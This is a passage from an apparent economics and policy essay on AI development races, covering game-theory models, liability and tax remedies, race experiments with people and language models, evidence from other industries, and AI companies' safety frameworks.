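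When news is slow, a firm that waits to check whether its rival has stopped spends a long time in avoidable danger. Both firms may therefore prefer to stop at the same moment without checking. With a delay of one period, waiting adds so little danger that each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. With a delay of half a period, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

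Even then, two willing firms may race forever. Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the chance of this at no more than 90% if news is delayed by half a period, and no more than 30% if news is instant. These figures come from one set of assumptions, but they suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm if developers deeply distrust each other, because each would have a reason to wait for the other but not enough confidence to go first.

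### Why the one-shot models warn against information

In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Part of the disagreement comes from that model's assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who let luck affect the outcome, explain that revealing capabilities may show rivals that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut back sharply on safety.

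Both effects are large in their model. Suppose losing is as bad as a disaster, and a lead only moderately affects who wins (a decisiveness of 6). Two states that know they are tied each choose a safety level of 1/3, which makes the risk of disaster 67%. If one is ahead by 1 instead, it chooses a safety level of about 0.95 while its rival drops to about 0.2, and the risk is 19%. Greater decisiveness makes close races more dangerous. At a decisiveness of 20, two tied states each choose a safety level of only 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for something that works.

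Ignorance about a rival can also start a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Fear of a German bomb was one reason the Manhattan Project continued while some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere.

The larger difference between the one-shot models and Fudenberg and Koh's is when the information arrives. In a one-shot race, a team learns its rival's capability and then makes a single choice that the rival can't respond to. A team that finds itself level with its rival can only use this knowledge to decide how much to cut back on safety. In a race over time, each firm keeps learning what the other is doing and can respond. This makes cheating less profitable, because the rival will stop pacing once it finds out.

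Knowing how far ahead a rival is can still be dangerous in a race over time, especially near the end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to make the early stages safer, because a leader that can see its rival is years from deployment has time to make its system safe. But a laggard that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that openness can carry a similar risk, because a laggard that had no chance of winning may learn enough from leaked secrets to make a reckless attempt worthwhile.

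Monitoring should therefore show what developers are doing while revealing as little as possible about how to copy it. If two firms are level and both follow a grim trigger strategy, each needs to know only whether the other is still keeping to the agreed pace. An evaluator with access to the firms' internal models could report that without publishing the models' designs or test scores. If one firm is behind, the leader also needs to know when the other has caught up, so the evaluator would have to reveal something about their positions. Such reports would also have to comply with competition law, and regulators are suspicious of rivals that exchange information about their plans.

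## Coordination compared with liability, taxes and mandates

When the threat of a race isn't enough to make rivals hold back, they could sign an agreement to slow down, or a government could change what they gain from speed. Liability makes a developer pay more for a disaster it causes. Taxes and subsidies change the price of going fast or being careful, while mandates forbid or punish some choices. Coordination leaves liability, prices and rules unchanged, but rivals slow down together, so a developer that takes more care doesn't fall behind.

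### How much a developer should pay for a disaster

Choi and colleagues work out the right amount of liability for a firm without rivals. A safe technology earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a further benefit of *C*. An unsafe one does harm *D* to society, of which the firm pays *L*. If the technology is unsafe with probability λ, deploying it is worth

(1 − λ) − λ*L* to the firm, and (1 − λ)(1 + *C*) − λ*D* to society.

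Society's payoff is exactly 1 + *C* times the firm's if *D* = (1 + *C*)*L*, which gives

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*)

The firm then gains from deploying whenever society does. The same payment also gives it the right incentive to wait and test.

For example, a safe product might earn the firm 100 and give consumers another 300, while an unsafe one does 2,000 of harm. *C* is then 3, so the firm should pay 500 if the product is unsafe. It will deploy if the risk is below 16.7%, which is also the best cutoff for society. If it had to pay the full 2,000, it would hold back any product with a risk above 4.8%, because it would bear all the harm but collect only a quarter of the benefit. If it paid only 100, it would accept any risk below 50%.

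To set the payment, a court or legislature has to know how much consumers gain as well as how much harm a disaster does. The right payment also depends on how much of the benefit the firm can collect. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that charges users everything the product is worth to them, so *C* is zero and the right payment is the full harm.

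### Why the race survives correct liability

This firm now has a rival with an equally good product. Each product has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, testing is perfect, and a firm that deploys first keeps 90% of the market. A disaster would cost a firm 500 if it had the whole market, or 250 if it had half.

Since the risk is above 16.7%, both the firms and society would be better off if the firms waited for their test results. Each firm would then expect a payoff of 48. But a firm that deploys early while its rival waits expects 53.6. If the rival deploys early, a firm expects 38 by doing the same and 22.4 by waiting. Both therefore deploy early, which leaves the two firms worse off by 20 in total and society by 80.

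Liability makes a firm pay for the damage it does to the public, but not for the customers it takes from its rival. A court could end this race by raising the payment above 656, which would leave waiting as the only equilibrium. That figure depends on the first mover's advantage and how similar the technologies are, so the court would have to know those too. The same payment would make a firm without rivals too cautious, because it would wait at any risk above 13%.

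The other way to end the race is to make coming first less valuable. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product. In the example, the firms would wait if the early firm could keep no more than about 65% of the market. They also suggest giving academic researchers more access to computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. Both policies would probably take years to work, and Choi and colleagues accept that direct regulation may be necessary.

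### Damage that nobody can pay for

A firm that can't pay the full damages for a disaster has too little reason to avoid causing one. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. If the firm without rivals owed 500 for a disaster but had only 300, it would deploy at any risk below 25%, compared with 16.7% if it could pay in full. Doubling the damages would not change the 25% threshold, because the firm would still lose only 300.

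Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent to the largest disasters. It also does little to deter a start-up that has staked everything on winning, since the start-up has little else to lose.

Guerreiro and colleagues model this limit by capping a developer's payments at its revenue in the same period. Charging for harm after it happens then fails, because the developer ignores all damage above the cap. They conclude that limited liability strengthens the case for acting before release, through compulsory insurance, an upfront tax, or testing and approval. Insurance works only if insurers are willing to offer it, and they note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. Even a rich developer might escape paying if nobody could trace the harm to its model.

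### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

A Pigouvian tax makes people pay for the harm they do to others. Guerreiro and colleagues show why such a tax can fail even without a race. Their model has a single developer, which is more optimistic than the regulator.

Suppose a product would earn 100 and might cause 1,000 in harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20% and the developer puts it at 5%. If the developer has to pay for the harm afterwards, it expects to pay 50 and releases the product, even though the regulator expects 200 in harm. An upfront tax of 200 would stop the release whatever the developer believed.

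But the upfront tax is less useful for deciding how many people should try the product first. In the model, a limited release may reveal how harmful a product is before everyone can buy it. An optimistic developer overestimates what it will gain from the test and underestimates the harm to outsiders, so it tests the product on too many people. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers. If the developer's estimate of the ratio of benefit to cost is twice the regulator's, it would choose four times as many testers as the regulator would.

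The regulator could correct this by adjusting the tax to the developer's beliefs, but it can't observe them. If it asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate for all developers doesn't work either, because those with different beliefs would run tests of different sizes.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of testers, look at the results, and then either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator can do both without knowing what the developer believes. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) instead combined compulsory testing with liability. They found that this combination worked even when liability was limited, provided that testing was cheap.

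The weakness of approval is that it depends on the regulator's judgment. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator in the model is never too pessimistic. A real regulator might be too pessimistic and could then block good products as easily as bad ones. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work better when developers know much more than regulators and both groups largely agree about the danger.

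They describe Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary test of this kind. Requiring every developer to test would make testing less of a disadvantage in a race, although developers with safer or simpler products might still get approval sooner.

### Making computing power more expensive

A government could also raise the price of the chips that developers use. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that this could make a race either safer or more dangerous. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one.

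A developer's performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the computing power it spends on performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

*s* = *AX*ₛ^α / *p*^θ

where *X*ₛ is the computing power it spends on safety. *A* and *B* are constants, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much better performance sets back safety. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). A higher price makes identical developers buy less computing power, so it increases safety only if

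θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both ½, so the cutoff is 1, and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 4 to 1). If a higher price leads it to halve both kinds of spending, that chance rises to 85% when θ is 2 but falls to 77% when θ is ½. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. A government therefore couldn't be confident that it should raise the price rather than lower it.

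A large enough subsidy for a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, but only if that developer doesn't value performance for its own sake. The other developers can no longer compete, so the winner is free to be careful, much as if the industry had been consolidated. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, even if it goes to the developer that fears disaster more. The less worried rival may cut corners on safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to offset the added risk. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, so they are not proven to hold in general.

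### Slowing adoption industry by industry

Taxes could also apply to the businesses that use AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so waiting has a benefit.

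In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 8%. The best plan is for the least dangerous industries to adopt it first and for the rest to follow over about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because faster improvement makes a disaster worse as well as making the technology more useful. If the harm is smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster improvement should instead speed up adoption.

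Firms adopt the technology too quickly if they ignore part of the harm it may cause. A tax equal to the expected value of the ignored harm corrects this, but the right amount is very sensitive to the assumptions. With the example's numbers, if an industry ignores harm worth twice its output every year, the first-year tax should be 71% of its output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 500% if it improves by 3.8%. A regulator that underestimated the rate of improvement by 1.2 percentage points could therefore set the tax at a seventh of the right level.

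The regulator would also need a different tax for each industry. A uniform tax slows adoption, but the firms with the least to lose from a disaster still adopt first, even if they would do the most damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which might profit from AI disinformation even if it was disastrous for democracy. They find that temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous industries can be better than no regulation, and that adding a uniform tax is better still.

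Their model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Joshua Gans has shown that faster adoption can be better if people learn about the harm through use and can reverse course. The model also concerns the spread of an existing technology, and its firms win no prize for adopting first, so it doesn't show whether the tax would slow a race to develop a new technology.

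### When a safety rule helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* examines when a race needs a safety rule. A team that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. Over time, teams copy others that are doing better.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything teams earn along the way. Two safe teams each expect half the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it and finish *s* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Measured per unit of time, safety is therefore better for both when (1 − *p*)*s* is less than 1, which means

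*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

That isn't enough to make safety spread. Suppose a team's rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team gets ½ of the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets (1 − *p*)*s* against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. Safety does better on average only if ½ is more than 1.5(1 − *p*)*s*, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

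If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, the two cutoffs are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of a setback | What teams end up doing | What would be best for them | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignoring safety | Ignoring safety | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Ignoring safety | Being safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Being safe | Being safe | None |

With more teams, the range in which a rule helps widens, because one reckless team can beat all the careful ones. In a long race, where teams depend mainly on what they earn along the way, they can be more careful than is good for them. *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging them to take more risk in that case.

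These recommendations use the teams' average payoff as the measure of welfare. A rule listed as harmful in the table makes the teams worse off, but the model leaves out bystanders, who might benefit from it. The finding is reasonable for a product whose failures harm only its maker, but it has little bearing on systems that could injure thousands of other people.

The model also shows that some penalties are too small to matter. In a short race, an unsafe team that gets caught loses its earnings for that round. Taking away its earnings in every later round as well doesn't change the result, because the prize is much larger. A regulator would have to take away the prize. If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast and have a 50% risk of a setback, the regulator would need to catch about 56% of them for safety to spread, assuming nobody else received the forfeited prize.

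Jensen and colleagues summarise a 2021 model by the same group, led by The Anh Han, that compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both can reduce risk, but only the taxes can also suppress worthwhile innovation. The group later proposed voluntary commitments to avoid over-regulation. Teams can choose to make a binding promise to be safe, and only those that break it face sanctions. The regulator then doesn't have to force safety on teams for which speed is better, but a reckless team can avoid sanctions by not making a promise.

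### Regulators that don't enforce the rules

A mandate also depends on the people who enforce it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models users deciding whether to adopt AI, developers deciding whether to follow safety rules, and regulators deciding whether to enforce those rules. The regulators might be private audit firms with their own profits to protect.

A developer follows the rules only if the expected penalty is more than the cost of compliance. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce the rules. If the penalty is 10, compliance costs 2 and everybody uses AI, more than 20% of regulators must enforce the rules for developers to comply. But in the basic model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules. Because enforcement costs them money, they stop, and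 developers then ignore the rules no matter how high the penalty is.

A government can pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This helps, but it can't keep every developer compliant, because if all of them complied, regulators would have nobody to catch and would stop enforcing the rules. Alternatively, users can refuse AI overseen by an ineffective regulator. Regulators then lose funding if they do a bad job, so they enforce the rules as long as that isn't too expensive. Users would need reliable information about each regulator's record. The same concern applies to the auditors under the White House accord, whom the companies hire themselves.

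### What an agreement adds

Under an agreement, a developer that slows down can expect its rivals to slow down too. Liability doesn't provide that assurance, so two firms that pay the right damages can still race. A law that set the same speed limit for every developer would provide it. But developers know more about their own systems than legislators do and could probably revise a limit more quickly. A foreign developer could also sign an agreement even if domestic law didn't apply to it.

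Developers will agree only to what is in their joint interest, so the value of an agreement depends on liability. In the two-firm example, suppose a firm with the whole market paid only 100 for a disaster. At a risk of 20%, both firms would then prefer to deploy early, so they would not agree to wait. If that firm had to pay the full 2,000, the two would agree to wait even at a risk of 5%, although the public would be better off with the product. At 500, the firms' joint interest matches society's, and an agreement could solve the remaining problem, the race. Choi and colleagues also recommend setting liability first and dealing with the race separately, but through regulation instead of an agreement.

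With the payment at 500, an agreement to wait would be useful when the risk is between 16.7% and 24.3%. Each firm would gain by breaking it if the risk is below about 20.8%, but not if the risk is higher. At a risk of 20%, a firm gains 5.6 by deploying early, so a penalty of 6 would be enough to stop it. An agreement that limited development instead of release would also need inspections, because rivals can't see each other's internal models.

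Outsiders are a harder problem. Suppose one of the two firms is foreign and will deploy early whatever happens. If the domestic firm waits, it expects 22.4 instead of 38, but the expected harm is still 400 because the foreign firm serves the whole market. This assumes that the products are equally dangerous and that harm depends on the size of the market. Restraint does more good if each developer's research adds its own danger. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

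Foreign competition also weakens domestic laws. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments may regulate too little to help their own developers win. Choi and colleagues cite the American government's plan to remove "burdensome regulation" and a European proposal to delay parts of the AI Act until 2027. They suggest that the United States and China may need to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to manage the dangers of nuclear weapons. A country can apply its liability and approval rules to foreign products sold in its own market, but not to systems that foreign developers use only at home. A higher chip price affects foreign developers only if they buy from the same suppliers.

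The table compares how the main remedies perform under four conditions that could make them fail.

| Remedy | The damage is more than a firm can pay | Developers underestimate the danger | One rival is not covered | Enforcement is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Firms ignore the part they can't pay | Firms expect to pay too little and take too much risk | The rival can take more risk and get ahead | Victims can't trace or recover the damage |
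| Upfront tax | Can stop a harmful release, but may not produce the right amount of testing | Can stop a harmful release, but firms test on too many people | The rival has lower costs | Firms avoid the tax |
| Higher price for computing power | Can help or harm, depending on θ | Can help or harm, depending on θ | The rival buys cheaper chips elsewhere | Firms get chips without paying the higher price |
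| Testing and approval | Still works | Still works if the regulator judges the danger correctly | The rival can deploy first | Firms ignore the rules |
| Agreement among developers | Firms may agree to too little care | Firms may see no need to agree | The rival gains on those that slow down | Firms cheat unless restraint is in their own interest |

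## What experiments, other industries and AI companies show

A race model predicts what developers will do if they respond to payoffs as the modeller assumes. To test whether competition lowers safety effort, a researcher would compare developers that differ only in how much competition they face. Nobody can do this with the handful of companies at the AI frontier. The available evidence comes from experiments in which paid volunteers or language models play a race game, from industries where competition varies, and from what AI companies have written and done.

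### People in a laboratory race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

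A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers faced no such risk. The table compares the main prediction of the experimenters' evolutionary model with how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Cap on the risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
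|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

People were no more careful with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, although Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that they would be. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

One possible reason is that the temptation to choose Unsafe is almost the same in both games, despite their different caps. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a cap of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. With a cap of 60%, the chance is 6.7% and the expected earnings are 103.

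People chose Unsafe more often when the cap was 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the experimenters added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous one. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, after adjusting for the player's own last choice and position in the race. That would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This fits the games played over time, in which a developer's restraint depends on what its rival has just done.

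The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first choice of the race. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that averages over all these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

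Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they say the results don't establish cause. Choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, so a player's position in the race partly reflects earlier choices. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would show whether position itself affects what players choose.

The larger limitation is that every player had one rival and competed for the same prize. Because nobody played without competition, the experiment can't show whether it makes people less careful. Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. Those experiments are more relevant to the effect of the prize, though they rarely involved a repeated race. This experiment also had no hazard externality, since a setback harmed only the player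 responsible.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported an experiment in which seven language models played the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

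People and models with similar averages could still behave very differently. People's choices varied widely, while most of the models repeated a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 responded to the cap on risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the cap was low and almost never when it was high. Claude Sonnet 5 was the model most like people in one respect, since its rival's last move best predicted its next one.

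Two of the models also played races with three, four or five companies. This is the closest either experiment came to varying competition, but the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

| Companies | Payoff per round if all are safe | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. Even a steady rise in unsafe choices would have been hard to interpret, because an extra company makes safety harder to afford as well as adding a rival. Companies share a fixed benefit in each round and each pay a fixed cost for safety, so five safe companies lose money every round, as the second column shows. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 55% of the time in races with two companies and 84% with three, but the two-company races came from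 a separate experiment that didn't match the larger ones.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on wording. The researchers described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In another test, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told eight different stories about the same game. The story affected the choices when P meant Safe but not when Q meant Safe.

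A player that understood the game would have ignored such changes. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The researchers did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may understand the game much better. The results could matter if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do, but they are poor evidence about companies run by people.

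### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got, as in Loury's patent race. A team that keeps working improves its result, but a rival may publish first.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied such races using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as resolution, or how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They estimated each project's importance by predicting its citations from facts researchers knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Compared with projects at the 10th percentile of importance, those at the 90th were 4 percentage points more likely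 to involve a race between teams. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Structures of important proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to study. Adjusting for measures of complexity hardly changed the results, but such measures could miss something, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded structural genomics teams, whose task is to fill gaps in the archive. Only about 20% of these teams' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so they have less reason to hurry. If difficulty explained the low quality of important structures, quality should fall with importance just as steeply for these teams, but it fell less steeply. The comparison assumes that important proteins are equally hard for both groups.

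Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers from several fields. Those who believed competition was fierce said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment makes this the cleanest evidence that competition itself is the cause, although the survey did not observe actual behavior.

In Hill and Stein's model, more valuable projects attract more teams, so scientists rush the work that matters most. Most AI race models leave out this effect because they fix the number of developers. If it also occurs in AI, developers will take the least care over the systems they expect to be most valuable.

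However, a poor protein structure is fairly harmless and can be fixed by redoing the work, which would not be true of an AI catastrophe. Other teams usually improved poor structures later, eventually recovering most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

When garages are careless in testing vehicle emissions, they harm outsiders, who breathe the exhaust. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage that fails too many loses customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and other testing stations in New York State, where the government fixes the price of a test. Among similar cars in similar areas, each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage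 points, from an average of 93%, which means that about one in every 80 cars that would have failed passed instead.

Stations in crowded neighbourhoods might pass more cars for reasons other than competition. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities. These stations have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. Both results suggest that stations facing competition pass more cars because they fear losing customers.

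The effect is much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms each local market has. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied what happened when it let more firms into 13 markets. They followed the same vehicles and firms over time and found that a new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so firms rejected only half as many polluting cars as before.

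The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little to it. Barahona and colleagues argue that this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had many rivals. The worked example of firms splitting a fixed pool of resources had a similar pattern. If AI resembles these markets, removing one of several frontier developers would improve safety little.

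Air pollution rose by about 20% in the markets that gained a firm, but traffic accidents did not increase, even though firms also became more lenient in safety inspections. The pollution result is less certain than the pass-rate result because the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, and more vehicles would produce more pollution anyway. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new firms opened. Barahona and colleagues think existing firms were building a reputation for easy passes, since they knew about a year ahead that a rival was coming. But these markets may already have been changing for some other reason.

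Inspection firms are an imperfect comparison for AI developers, whose customers usually want a system that works. They are more like the auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord, who may have the same reason to be lenient as a garage that competes for customers.

### When competition rewards care

From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed with utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for nationwide trends and any fixed differences between the two groups. It assumes that safety would otherwise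 have changed by the same amount in both.

Safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. They had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. On a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggested that the cost of a shutdown explains this. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so in a competitive market it loses a lot of profit every day it is offline. A utility with regulated prices had less to lose because it could pass many of its costs on to customers.

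Later work weakened this result. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies and found that deregulation had a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The data still do not support the fear that competition would make the plants more dangerous, although small effects are hard to detect because accidents are rare. The data also do not measure the risk of a meltdown, which matters most, so Hausman had to assume that it moves in the same direction as the smaller incidents.

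Carelessness was expensive for these owners because a safety failure stopped the plant from earning money, and a strong regulator could shut down a plant it considered unsafe. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant that is about to close and has little future profit to protect. Unlike AI developers, plant owners also had no prize for finishing first, so they had little reason to cut corners. In most countries, no regulator can take AI models offline as easily as the American regulator can close a reactor.

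### What AI companies have written and done

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the existing danger. Tan's model of preemption is based on the same reasoning.

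These clauses are first-hand evidence that the companies expected competition to affect their safeguards. They don't show that it has, because a company can have such a clause without using it. The clauses could also encourage restraint, as the threat of a race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if rivals can tell when a developer has relaxed its safeguards.

There is also evidence that companies are testing less and promising less. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety tests that had previously taken months. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that there was pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, and we can't tell from the number of days alone how much safety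 the company gave up. A year later, OpenAI published the statement of principles that no longer mentions stepping aside for a safer rival.

But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, although most of these commitments remain voluntary.

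In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both companies had close rivals, so competition does not always override safety concerns.

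It is less clear how much the companies gave up. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company might also hold back an unreliable model for commercial reasons, just as a nuclear plant's owner tries to avoid accidents that would stop the plant from earning money.

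None of these cases can isolate the effect of competition, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without rivals. Without them, OpenAI might have tested GPT-6.1 Astra for longer, or might not have built it so soon. Over the same period, models also became more capable, which gave companies more reason to be careful, and governments and the public paid more attention to them. The cases also lack a comparison group like the structural genomics teams, since every frontier developer faces much the same competition and reacts to the others.

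The public record is also selective. A company has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible and to keep quiet about a test it skipped. Counting announcements would therefore overstate how careful companies are, and relying on leaks would understate it.

Better evidence would need a change in competition that affected some developers or products more than others, for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose one company unexpectedly released a strong coding model but had nothing comparable for medical advice. Researchers could then check whether its competitors shortened testing of their coding products more than testing of their medical ones. They would need dated records of the tests each company planned and completed, and of the problems it knew about at release. Companies rarely publish these records, but an outside auditor or a court could ask for them.

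## How courts and competition agencies weigh economic models

A court that obtained such records would still have to decide how far to trust a model built on them. Judges and competition agencies demand different facts depending on what they are using economic theory for.

| Use of theory | What it helps decide | Facts usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping a legal rule | What judges must ask in later cases | Reason to think the effect occurs in some markets |
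| Making a claim plausible | Whether a case deserves a closer look or a trial | Nothing in the known facts that makes the theory implausible |
| Predicting a merger's effects | Whether two firms may combine | Measured inputs, company documents, evidence from similar events |
| Proving what happened | Whether a firm broke the law, and what it owes | Records from the market itself, and a way to rule out other causes |

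### When theory shapes a rule

American courts judge most business agreements by their effect on competition, under a test called the rule of reason. Some agreements, such as price fixing among rivals, are illegal *per se*, so the firms can't defend them by pointing to benefits. For almost a century, the *per se* rule also covered manufacturers that set a minimum price for the shops selling their goods.

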